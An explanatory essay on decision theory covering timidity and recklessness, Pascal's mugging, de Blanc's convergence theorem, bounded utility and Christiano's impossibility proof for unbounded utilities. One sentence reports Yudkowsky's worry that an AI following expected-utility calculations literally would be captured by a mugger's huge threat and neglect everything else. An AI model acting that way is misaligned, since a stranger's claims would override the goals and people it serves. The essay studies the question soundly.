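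In the classic form of this worry, the choice between two policies today could depend on how many people flourished in ancient Egypt, which many philosophers find absurd. A timid theory could avoid this by requiring that a known amount of value elsewhere never affects which option is better. Hayden Wilkinson argues that such a theory still faces a problem when the amount is unknown. Russell (2021) sets out this "Indology" argument in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. Fanaticism is Wilkinson's term for recklessness.

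Consider someone who prefers one unit of value for sure to a 1 per cent chance of any prize, and who ignores known amounts of value elsewhere. She is very uncertain how good or bad life was in the ancient Indus Valley, and her probabilities for the total value of those lives follow a Cauchy distribution, a symmetrical curve with long tails. Half the probability lies within 100 units of the middle. She can add one unit for sure or take a 1 per cent chance of adding a million.

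The sure unit lifts the total above the middle value only if the Indus Valley fell short of that value by less than one unit, which has a probability of about 0.32 per cent. The gamble does so if the valley fell short by less than a million units and the gamble also pays off, which has a probability of about 0.5 per cent. The gamble is also more likely to reach every other level of total value, so it stochastically dominates the sure unit. If she accepts that a stochastically dominant prospect is better, she must choose the gamble.

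But if she learned how much value the Indus Valley contained, she would prefer the sure unit, whatever the amount. She already knows what years of research would lead her to conclude, yet she must hold the opposite view until she has done it. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness.

Russell replies that recklessness leads to the same kind of inconsistency. The argument for recklessness assumes that if one option is not better than another given any possible answer to a question, it is not better before we know the answer. But if recklessness is correct, some variant of the St Petersburg gamble is better than every one of its possible prizes. If X and Y are two independent gambles of this sort, and Y's prizes are slightly better than X's, then Y is better than X. But once we know which prize Y has given, X is better than that prize, whatever it is. So a reckless agent also prefers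 an option that she knows she will regret, and we can't use the assumption to defend recklessness.

Russell makes a similar reply to the argument from distant galaxies. That argument naturally relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Suppose that only the number of happy lives matters, and let W be a lottery that creates 2^n lives with probability 1/2^n for each positive integer n. Let X and Y be lotteries with the same probabilities as W but one fewer life in every outcome. W is better than each of them, so by separability, W here and W again in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

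But we can arrange X and Y so that together they always create as many lives as two copies of W. If an extra coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each still have the right probabilities. Separability therefore implies that one pair is better than another that always creates the same number of lives.

Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability may be acceptable and object only to the dramatic ones that timidity implies. A version of separability restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes is consistent and still supports their argument. Russell suspects that any reason to accept this version is equally a reason to accept the general principle. But the galaxy example has only three possible cases, and the failure of separability for infinite lotteries doesn't make its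 conclusion any less strange. Russell's proof mainly gives us a reason to put less trust in our intuition about such cases.

Russell also describes bounded theories that avoid some of these costs. One gives each galaxy its own bounded utility and adds them up, so what happens far away never affects which local option is better. But the total then depends on where people live. If each galaxy's utility is n/(n + 1,000), where n is its population, a million people in one galaxy have a total utility of 0.999, while half a million in each of two galaxies have 1.996. And when a distant galaxy is close to its limit, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here.

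Another function, U(n) = −2^(−n), has an upper limit of 0 and depends only on the total number of happy lives. If m more people have lived in ancient Egypt, every utility is multiplied by 2^(−m), so the ranking of our options stays the same. But if we extend the function to bad outcomes by letting n be negative, utility falls without limit, from −1,024 at n = −10 to about −1 million at n = −20. An agent with this function is timid about gains but reckless about losses, since she would accept any sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one.

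Russell proves that, under several further assumptions, any theory that ignores known amounts of value elsewhere must be reckless about gains or about losses. One of these assumptions is that an even chance of a good or a bad outcome is always good, bad or neutral overall. Christian Tarsney rejects this assumption, and his theory ranks one prospect above another only if the first stochastically dominates the second. The theory can therefore avoid recklessness, but it treats many extreme gambles as incomparable with sure gains, so it gives no reason to refuse those gambles either.

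## Pascal's mugging: the size of the offer against its probability

In the chains of offers, Omega and the devil state the probability of each prize, and we take their figures as given. When a stranger makes an enormous promise, we have to estimate the probability that he will keep it, and we tend to believe him less the more he promises. Whether he can persuade an expected utility maximiser depends on how quickly that probability falls as the promised utility grows.

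### Yudkowsky's threat and Bostrom's promise

Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. In this notation, one arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. Even if the probability that the stranger is telling the truth has as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it leaves a number of much the same size.

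Yudkowsky would refuse to pay, but he could not say which step of the calculation was wrong. He worried that an AI built to follow such calculations literally would neglect everything else because of the threat.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to return tomorrow with twice as much. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger raises the offer to 100 livres. He puts the chance that the mugger would keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, or 20,000 livres. At those odds the promise would be worth 20 livres, twice what Pascal would give up. But Pascal answers that his estimate was for a promise of 100 livres. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000, and doubts that he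 has that much money.

The mugger now turns from money to happy days of life. Pascal agrees that his utility is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he neither avoids risk nor cares less about later days. The mugger claims to have magical powers, which Pascal thinks has a probability of 1 in a quadrillion (10^15). Pascal gives a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant.

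They agree that the 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger calls this 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair trade, but he offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is

10^18 × 10^(−16) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 utils,

and he hands over his wallet.

The offer succeeds because Pascal values every additional day equally. Suppose instead that he expects another 10,000 happy days anyway and that each further day adds less value than the one before. In the table, his probability and the value of the first extra day stay the same, and only how value grows with the number of days changes.

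| Utility of x extra days | Expected gain from 10^18 days, before paying | Promise that would make the trade fair |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100 utils | 10^16 days |
| 10,000 × ln(1 + x/10,000) | about 3 × 10^(−11) utils | a number of days with about 434 billion digits |
| 10,000 × x/(x + 10,000) | about 10^(−12) utils | none |

With logarithmic or bounded utility, Pascal should keep his wallet. If his utility is logarithmic, however, the mugger could still get the wallet by promising more, because Pascal has assigned the same probability to every possible promise. As long as he doesn't change that probability, only an upper limit on his utility protects him however large the promise.

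### When a larger promise always wins

Let p(n) be the probability that the stranger honours a promise of size n if we pay, and u(n) the utility this would add. For now, suppose that we have no chance of the prize if we refuse. If paying costs c utils, an expected-utility maximiser pays when

p(n)·u(n) > c.

Let u(n) be the utility of an offer of size n, and p(n) the probability that the mugger delivers it. He can get us to give up any amount of utility exactly when p(n)·u(n) has no upper limit. If the product never exceeds some number K, nothing he promises can make us give up more than K utils. Unbounded utility alone therefore doesn't make someone vulnerable, because p(n) may fall fast enough to keep the product bounded.

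Suppose a promise of size n comes true with probability p(n) = 1/n, so a promise ten times as large is a tenth as likely. The table gives the expected utility, p(n)·u(n), for three growth models.

| Size of promise, n | u(n) = n | u(n) = ln(1 + n) | u(n) = n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.24 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0069 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000014 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a mugger promises a payoff of size n, and the probability that he delivers it is 1/n. If utility is linear, the offer's expected value is one util however much he promises, so we should never give up more than that. If utility is logarithmic, raising an already large promise makes the offer worse. If utility is quadratic, he can promise enough to justify any demand, unless the probability instead falls at least as fast as 1/n².

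*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who won't state a probability until he knows the prize. He gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/[10^6 × (x + 1,000)], so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day to him. The mugger replies that his Boss will arrange for 2^x other people to promise Pascal the same x days. If each of them is as likely to deliver as the mugger, their promises of 100 days are together worth over 100,000 days in expectation, even if Pascal gives the story about the Boss only a 1 in 10^18 chance of being true.

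Pascal then replaces x with 2^x in his formula. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for the new function is that it lets him keep his wallet. The new function may not be steep enough. The total on offer is x·2^x days, so once the mugger has named x, the expected gain is about x millionths of a day, multiplied by the probability of the story. If x is large enough, this gain still outweighs the loss of the wallet. Pascal would do better to apply his first formula to the total number of days, but he would still need a reason to believe that the probability falls this fast.

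### Why a prior based on description length falls too slowly

Solomonoff induction is a well-known way of setting probabilities before seeing any evidence, and it favours simple hypotheses. If the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis is k bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior probability of roughly 2^(−k). Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely, but many enormous numbers have short descriptions.

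The table assumes a programming language in which "^" means "to the power of" and each character takes eight bits. The last column shows how long a description would have to be for its prior to be as low as 1/n.

| Number of lives promised, n | Bits needed to write n | Bits needed for a prior of 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 40 | 60 |
| 10^100 (a googol) | 48 | 332 |
| 10^10^100 (a googolplex) | 72 | about 3.3 × 10^100 |

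Suppose that describing the stranger's magic powers takes another 1,000 bits. A promise to save a googol lives then has a prior of about 1 in 10^315, so its expected value is far less than one life. A promise to save a googolplex lives has a prior of about 1 in 10^323, but a googolplex has a googol zeros, and multiplying it by this probability removes only 323 of them.

Logarithmic utility doesn't solve the problem. It makes the promise of a googolplex lives negligible, but the stranger can put another "10^" in front of the number. This adds only 24 bits to the description, and the logarithm of the new number is more than a googolplex.

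In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers Bostrom's numbers too small to show the problem that he himself had in mind. He is willing to put the chance that a random stranger can deliver 10^18 days below 1 in 10^18, which is enough to refuse the offer. To outweigh a prior based on description length, the stranger needs a number at least as large as a googolplex. Bostrom's Pascal could have kept his wallet by being more sceptical, but a large enough offer would overcome that scepticism too.

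Solomonoff's prior depends on the length of a program, not on how much time or memory it takes to run. We could also penalise hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but Yudkowsky doubts that they are less likely. With such a penalty, we might have to conclude that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

### De Blanc's theorem

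Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a version of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that the trouble doesn't depend on a mugger. In de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent sends whole numbers to an unknown environment and receives whole numbers back. It has tried finitely many inputs so far. The theorem has three conditions:

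- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far. A function is computable if some program works out its value for every input.
- These probabilities don't fall too fast. Some program can take the position of any such function in a list of all programs and return a positive number no greater than the function's probability.
- The agent's utility depends on the output it receives, and the absolute value of this utility is always at least as great as that of some unbounded computable function.

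Then, for every input that the agent has not yet tried, the sum that defines its expected utility,

Σ p(f)·U(f(k)),

does not converge. Here k is the input, f runs over the hypotheses and U is the utility function. It follows that a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities under such a prior if and only if it is bounded.

The proof uses a function B(x), the largest output that any of the first x programs produces for the input k. B(x) exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. De Blanc turns each program that sets a new record into a hypothesis that agrees with all the data so far but predicts, for the untried input, an outcome whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(x). The probabilities of these hypotheses have a positive computable lower bound, so B(x) is infinitely often greater than one divided by the probability. Infinitely many terms of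 the expected-utility sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge, because the terms of a convergent sum must approach zero.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and compares whole policies. If its utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can detect, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If its utility is also unbounded below in this way, it is undefined. De Blanc had in mind agents such as AIXI, a theoretical AI that plans with a prior over all computable environments. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI to a wider class of utility functions. Some of its hypotheses predict only a finite part of the future. They argue that we can read the missing probability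 as total ignorance as naturally as a chance of death, and this choice affects how the agent calculates expected utility.

De Blanc's theorem doesn't prove that unbounded utility is inconsistent, although people sometimes read it this way, according to an article on LessWrong. In the earlier example where exactly n planets exist with probability 1/2^n, utility has no upper limit but its expected value is 2. That prior falls too fast to satisfy the theorem's second condition. Someone could also reject the first condition by ruling out some computable environments.

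The theorem also does not cover every unbounded utility function. De Blanc gives the counterexample of an agent whose utility is the length of the shortest program that produces everything the agent perceives. This utility is unbounded but not computable, and its expected value is finite. He also questions the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions, since people care about their families and not just about what they perceive of them. The theorem does not settle whether expected utility converges for a utility function that depends on other facts.

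### What paying or refusing reveals

An expected-utility maximiser who refuses to pay shows only that p(n)·u(n) is at most c, and one who pays shows only that it is at least c. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines turning down an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars. He accepts that refusing commits him to giving the offer a probability of about 1 in 3↑↑↑3 or less of being genuine. But this follows only if utility is linear in lives. If the utility of saving lives has an upper limit, he could refuse and still assign a far higher probability.

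Someone might refuse the mugger because her utility is bounded, because she thinks the probability of the mugger delivering falls steeply as the offer grows, because she ignores small probabilities, or because she has a policy of not rewarding muggers. We can tell these reasons apart by making her other offers. Suppose an audited lottery that she trusts completely sells tickets with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The table shows how she would respond if only one of the four reasons applied to her.

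| Reason for refusing the stranger | $5 ticket, ever larger prize | Same ticket, ever lower price | Stranger's offer, if nobody could learn of it or repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility has a low upper limit | refuses | eventually buys | refuses |
| Probability falls steeply with the promise | eventually buys | eventually buys | refuses |
| She ignores small probabilities | refuses | refuses | refuses |
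| She never rewards muggers | eventually buys | eventually buys | pays |

No one could run an audited lottery for a googolplex lives, so these questions work only for prizes that a lottery could really award. For larger prizes, we would again be extending a growth model without evidence.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek makes a similar comparison between two offers. A shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. A warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but would refuse the man's and accept the warlord's.

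This suggests that we don't refuse the man simply because success is unlikely. But he promises to save hundreds of millions of times as many lives. If the expected values are equal and every life counts the same, his success must be hundreds of millions of times less likely than snow. Someone who ignores probabilities below some threshold between the two probabilities would make the same choices. To rule out this explanation, we would have to give both offers the same prize and the same probability.

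### Hanson's penalty on claims of great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested why p(n) might fall as fast as 1/n. Few of n people can be in a position to decide alone what happens to all of them, so your prior probability of being in that position should be about 1/n. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty. With linear utility, the penalty keeps p(n)·u(n) from growing with n. Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also defends a linear prior, which limits how much an agent can lose.

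The penalty isn't enough on its own. If your probability is exactly 1/n, then paying five dollars to save n people saves one life on average, which you may consider a bargain. Worse, a prior that gives a probability of 1/n to saving n lives, 1/(n + 1) to saving n + 1, and so on makes each possibility add one expected life, so the sum is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for long descriptions. A hypothesis with a description of k bits then contributes about

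2^(−k) × (1/n) × n = 2^(−k)

expected lives, and these contributions add up to a finite total because the prior probabilities do. But if utility were quadratic in lives, each contribution would be 2^(−k)·n, and the sum would diverge again.

His main objection is that evidence might never overcome such a low prior. In one of his dialogues, the mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky to prove his powers. The other person still refuses to believe that the mugger can save a googolplex lives, because that would require about a googol bits of evidence, more than any human could take in. Later, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy but also imply that our descendants could number a googolplex, so the same person has to reject them.

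The penalty allows us to believe in large but ordinary influence. Yudkowsky supposes that the hundred billion people who have ever lived determine whether the universe will contain about 10^80 centuries of life. The penalty makes this hypothesis about 10^68 times less likely, but 226 bits of evidence can offset that, and we get far more than 226 bits by looking around the room.

We can also respond to the mugger's evidence without dropping the penalty. Suppose that what he shows us is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. The probability rises from 1/n to a billion divided by n, and paying then saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever n is. The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number and has to provide better evidence. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning suspicious, since the person hands over five dollars while remaining almost certain that it will do no good. If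 the sky opened, Yudkowsky would pay, but he would also reconsider whether his prior had been sensible.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* uses "dogmatism" to mean responding to the mugger with extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken. It defends dogmatism as the most promising response, but allows that a prior that penalises large utilities can still lead us to take some long shots.

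Hanson's argument also depends on what the mugger offers. It relies on counting the people who might have been in your position, so it hardly applies to an agent that wants paper clips, because paper clips make no decisions. Yudkowsky mentions a version that counts everything the decision could affect, not only people. That version would cover paper clips, but not a promise of n utils to a single person in a single moment.

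### Ignoring small probabilities

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. If the threshold is one in a million, Bostrom's Pascal can ignore the mugger's promise without bounding his utility function or becoming more confident that the mugger is lying.

The simplest version of this rule fails when every outcome is unlikely. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some very large number. If there are 10 million possible values, you have a one-in-ten-million chance of losing a dollar and will win about $5 million on average, so the game is clearly worth playing. But each outcome has a probability below one in a million, so under the rule you would ignore them all.

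*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* reviews several repairs. One is to ignore unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes, but versions of this approach lead to cyclic preferences or make us choose an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. Another repair, tail discounting, ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends. In Pruss's game, this removes the few largest and smallest payments and leaves the value almost unchanged. If Pascal pays the mugger, the promised 10^18 days lie at the top end, so he ignores them.

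Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities makes a person timid near it. With a threshold of one in a million, a chance just above it of saving one life can be better than a chance just below it of saving a googolplex lives. Francis attributes this objection to Hayden Wilkinson. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some arguments against limiting the influence of tiny probabilities apply only to the less plausible ways of doing so, and that others also cause difficulties for people who set no limit.

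As the offer of 10^100 utils showed, someone who ignores small probabilities can't measure large utilities by tiny chances of them. She might try to measure them in steps instead. Suppose she is indifferent between A for sure and a 1 in 1,000 chance of B, between B and a 1 in 1,000 chance of C, and between C and a 1 in 1,000 chance of D. Multiplying the ratios makes D a billion times as good as A. But if someone offers her a one-in-a-billion chance of D, she won't give up even a thousandth of A for it. This ratio doesn't predict her choice, so calling D "a billion times as good" needs a justification other than her choices between gambles.

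Kaczmarek proposes ignoring outlandish outcomes instead of unlikely ones. An outcome is outlandish if it is possible only under models of the world that we hardly believe. Ten heads in a row is unlikely but fits our usual picture of the world, whereas rescue by interdimensional magic would force us to abandon that picture. A mugger who starts with a plausible promise must eventually offer something outlandish, because the world as we understand it limits what one person can do.

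This explains why we might accept the warlord's offer and refuse the magician's, and it lets us accept lotteries with very low but well-understood odds. It also gives the right result in serious scientific disagreements. If a device would destroy the world according to one theory of physics and do nothing according to another, and we find both theories equally plausible, we are not allowed to ignore the danger. But we still have to decide how little credence makes a model negligible, and we would treat two models just above and just below that level very differently, so the difficulty with thresholds returns.

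### Limiting utility

Bounded utility stops the mugger for a different reason. If no promise can add more than G utils, p(n)·u(n) never exceeds G, even if we give every promise the same probability. Whether we should refuse a particular demand still depends on its size, on G, and on the probability that the mugger is honest. If G is a million utils and that probability is one in a thousand, he can get up to 1,000 utils from us.

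A limit on the utility of one good protects us only from promises of that good. Someone whose utility levels off as the number of people saved grows might still value each extra day of her own life equally, so a mugger could promise her more days. He could also promise n utils instead of n units of some good, and then she has reason to refuse only if the probability is low enough or her utility as a whole is limited.

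The chains of offers showed the drawbacks of bounding utility as a whole. Someone who rejects bounded utility because of those drawbacks needs one of the other replies to Pascal's mugging.

### Policies against muggers and rival possibilities

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* objects that if we take every tiny threat seriously, anyone can control us by making up a large enough number, and others will try once they hear that it works. This is a good reason to refuse ordinary extortion. But if paying brings a thousand more muggers who each ask for five dollars, paying costs only about a thousand times as much. As long as p(n)·u(n) has no upper limit, a larger promise can outweigh that cost.

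The argument works better against threats than against promises. If people know that we pay, more of them may threaten to kill n people, and some may carry out the threat. The harm from a reputation for paying then also grows with n, and might exceed the benefit of giving in now. With Bostrom's promise, a reputation for paying only attracts more promises, and Pascal believes each is worth accepting.

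We might also refuse because the mugger could do the opposite of what he says, or because keeping our money could bring an equally large reward elsewhere. Then p(n) in the formula must be the amount by which paying raises the probability of the prize. Hiller and Hasan defend a "many muggers" reply of this kind, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that many possible gods might reward different beliefs. They argue that we may discount the mugger's offer if refusing could bring many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned.

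Yudkowsky replies that the possibilities would have to balance almost perfectly. Even if paying makes the rescue of n people more likely than their death by only one part in 10^100, that difference outweighs everything else when n is a googolplex. The mugger's statement that he will save them is some evidence, however weak, that he is more likely to save them than to kill them. So we need a reason to think that the difference shrinks at least as fast as n grows, and Hanson's penalty is meant to provide one.

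The comparison with rival possibilities is more useful when the stakes are large but limited. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) discusses unlikely catastrophes from physics experiments, where p is the probability of a disaster and I is its impact. It recommends finding a lower bound for p and an upper bound for I, then looking for other hypotheses whose product is as large or larger, before letting p·I guide a decision. The upper bound prevents anyone from making the case more urgent merely by naming a bigger impact. The paper's estimates would still justify research if its probabilities were a thousand times lower, unless Pascal's mugging requires us to discount the impact very heavily.

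## Why expected utility fails for some gambles when utility is unbounded

When a mugger names a single prize, expected utility can always rank paying against refusing, even if the ranking looks wrong. Other gambles have infinitely many possible prizes, and if utility is unbounded, their expected utility may be infinite or undefined.

### The St Petersburg gamble in utils

A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands tails. If this happens on toss n, the player gets a prize worth 2^n utils, measured from an outcome C with utility 0. The chance of this is 1/2^n, so each possible value of n adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 util to the expected utility. Since n has no upper limit, the expected utility is infinite.

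If an agent's utility is unbounded above, we can construct these prizes. For every n, some outcome is worth at least 2^n utils to her. If it is worth more, say v utils, the prize can be a 2^n/v chance of that outcome and C otherwise.

| Gamble | What each toss adds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The St Petersburg gamble | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | infinite |
| The same gamble with every prize doubled | 2 + 2 + 2 + … | infinite |
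| A half chance of the gamble, with C otherwise | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + … | infinite |
| A one-in-a-million chance of it, with C otherwise | 0.000001 + 0.000001 + … | infinite |

Doubling the prizes gives the player more however many times the coin is tossed, and hardly anyone would be indifferent between playing the gamble and having a one-in-a-million chance to play it. But comparing their expected utilities gives no reason to prefer any of the four options to another.

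No finite utility is high enough for this gamble. A shorter version that pays only if tails comes up within the first k tosses has finitely many prizes and an expected utility of k, and the full gamble is at least as good however the coin lands. Since k can be as large as we like, the full gamble is better than every outcome, including every prize it could pay. Any positive chance p of the full gamble is also better than every outcome, because p·k grows without limit too. An agent with unbounded utility who has preferences about this gamble therefore violates the continuity axiom.

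The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs show how she can lose by it. Suppose she holds a St Petersburg gamble, and a genie offers to tell her which prize it will yield. Every possible prize is finite, so once she hears which one it is, she will give up 2 utils to exchange it for a new St Petersburg gamble. That leaves her with a gamble like the one she started with, less 2 utils. If she foresees this, she will give up 1 util to keep the genie quiet. She would do better to listen and keep the prize, but her preferences would lead her to exchange it.

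### Christiano's impossibility proof

So far the trouble might seem to lie in how we add up expected utilities. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published a proof that the preferences themselves conflict. He doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that her preferences are complete or transitive. He assumes only that she can have preferences between any two probability distributions over outcomes, and shows that these preferences can't meet all of three conditions:

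- Antisymmetry: no two gambles are each better than the other. It follows that no gamble is better than itself.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₃, … such that each of them for sure is worse than an even chance of X₀ or the next outcome in the sequence.
- Dominance: if we replace every prize in a gamble with something better, the whole gamble becomes better, even if it has infinitely many prizes.

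If the agent has a utility function, the second condition means that, from X₁ on, each outcome is more than twice as far above X₀ in utility as the one before. Utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on satisfy this condition.

Let G be the gamble that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. We replace each prize as follows.

| Probability | Prize in G | Replacement |
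|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ | an even chance of X₀ or X₁ |
| 1/4 | X₁ | an even chance of X₀ or X₂ |
| 1/8 | X₂ | an even chance of X₀ or X₃ |
| 1/16 | X₃ | an even chance of X₀ or X₄ |

Every replacement is better than the prize it replaces, so by dominance the new gamble is better than G. The new gamble gives X₁ only through the first row, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. It gives X₂ only through the second, with probability 1/8, and X₃ with probability 1/16. X₀ can come from any row, with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. These are the probabilities in G, so the new gamble is G. G is therefore better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

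The proof rearranges only probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, so their order and grouping make no difference. It never adds up utilities. This answers one reader's objection that the proof rearranges an infinite series that doesn't converge.

With bounded utility, the sequence must end. If no outcome is more than 10 utils above X₀, and X₁ is 1 util above it, then X₄ must be more than 8 utils above X₀, and X₅ would have to be more than 16 above it, which exceeds the limit. Christiano also notes that he could replace "more than twice as good" with the weaker condition that each outcome makes up for a tiny reduction in the chance of getting it. This is close to what Beckstead and Thomas mean by not being timid.

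Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility could give up dominance and treat all gambles with infinite expected utility as equal or incomparable. Christiano finds the results hard to accept. For example, an agent who did this and faced a 1 per cent chance of a St Petersburg gamble and a 99 per cent chance of a billion years of torture wouldn't care if the two probabilities were swapped. He grants that his proof only forces the agent to violate dominance somewhere, not necessarily in this case.

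A commenter defended giving up dominance for such gambles. The St Petersburg gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes, so any principle that judges a gamble by its possible outcomes will make it better than itself. The commenter concluded that we should limit the principle to gambles that are not better than every one of their possible outcomes. Christiano replied that if a mixture of gambles, each better than a given outcome, can fail to be as good as that outcome, then the numbers behind the agent's choices should no longer be called utilities.

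### Christiano's stronger results

His other proofs use weaker forms of dominance. One applies when outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose the prizes alternate between good and bad, and each is three times as far from zero as the last.

| First tails on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
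| Utility | 1 | −3 | 9 | −27 | 81 | −243 |

If the agent learns that the first tails comes on toss 1 or 2, this gamble has an expected utility of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3. If she learns that it comes on toss 3 or 4, the expected utility is −3, and for toss 5 or 6 it is −27. For every such pair of tosses, the gamble is worse than a sure outcome of utility 0.

But we can also pair the tosses differently. If the coin stops on toss 1, she gets 1 util. If she learns that it stops on toss 2 or 3, her expected utility is 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 9 = 1, and if she learns that it stops on toss 4 or 5, it is 9. With this pairing, the gamble is better than the sure outcome in every case.

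The principle here is only that a gamble is better than a sure outcome if every part of it is better, and worse if every part is worse. The agent can't avoid the problem by refusing to compare infinite gambles with one another, because the principle compares a gamble with a single ordinary outcome. Christiano at first found it hard to name a more basic axiom, though he later became more sympathetic to giving this one up.

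Agents whose utility is unbounded only upwards, and who are indifferent between all gambles with infinite expected utility, can satisfy a form of dominance on which better prizes never make a gamble worse. But they must regard a half chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble as no worse than playing it for certain. Christiano proves that no transitive preferences with unbounded utility can satisfy this form of dominance and also rank every mixture of a better and a worse gamble strictly between the two.

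### McGee's bets

McGee's argument for bounded utility, mentioned earlier in connection with the offer of 10^100 utils, uses infinitely many bets instead of one infinite gamble. Yudkowsky works through the numbers in *Trust in Bayes*. The payoffs again depend on which toss of a coin first lands tails, and the table gives the agent's gains and losses in utils.

| First tails on toss | Probability | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets |
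|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | | | | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | +3 | −4 | | | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | | +9 | −10 | | −1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | | | +21 | −22 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | | | | +45 | −1, after a loss of 46 on bet 5 |
| Expected gain | | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | |

Each bet is worth taking on its own, but if she takes them all, she loses 1 util wherever the coin stops. Nobody can offer the whole series to someone with bounded utility, because the winnings have to keep growing. If no outcome is more than 1,000 utils better than what she has, nobody can offer her the ninth bet, which would have to pay 1,533.

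The commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* who compared McGee's argument with the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − … had a point that we can check here. Multiply each entry in the table by its probability and write the results in order:

−1/2 + 3/4 − 1 + 9/8 − 10/8 + 21/16 − 22/16 + …

Grouping the terms by bet gives 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which adds up to 1/2. Grouping them by toss gives −1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 − …, which adds up to −1. The terms approach 1.5 in size instead of shrinking to zero, so the ungrouped series has no sum.

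The loss is still real, because wherever the coin stops, at most two bets pay or cost anything, and together they come to −1. It is a mistake to infer that taking all the bets is good because taking each one is. Someone who takes the first ten has a 1 in 2,048 chance of winning 3,069 utils, which adds about 1.5 utils to her expected utility and outweighs her probable loss of 1. Each further bet moves the big win to a later and less likely toss, and if she takes them all, there is no toss on which she wins. Yudkowsky concludes that she has no reason to treat the infinite series like a very long finite one. She can take some huge number of bets and stop.

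*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) defends the same conclusion with a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants as much apple as she can get, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and God will expel her if she takes infinitely many pieces. For each piece, she does better to take it than to leave it, whatever other pieces she takes. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that she must take them all. An option that is better whatever else we choose must belong to the best plan when there are finitely many choices, but when there are infinitely many, there may be no best plan.

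This settles the case in which Eve decides about all the pieces at once. If she has to decide about them one by one, can't commit herself in advance, and is sure that no choice affects later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. They think she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

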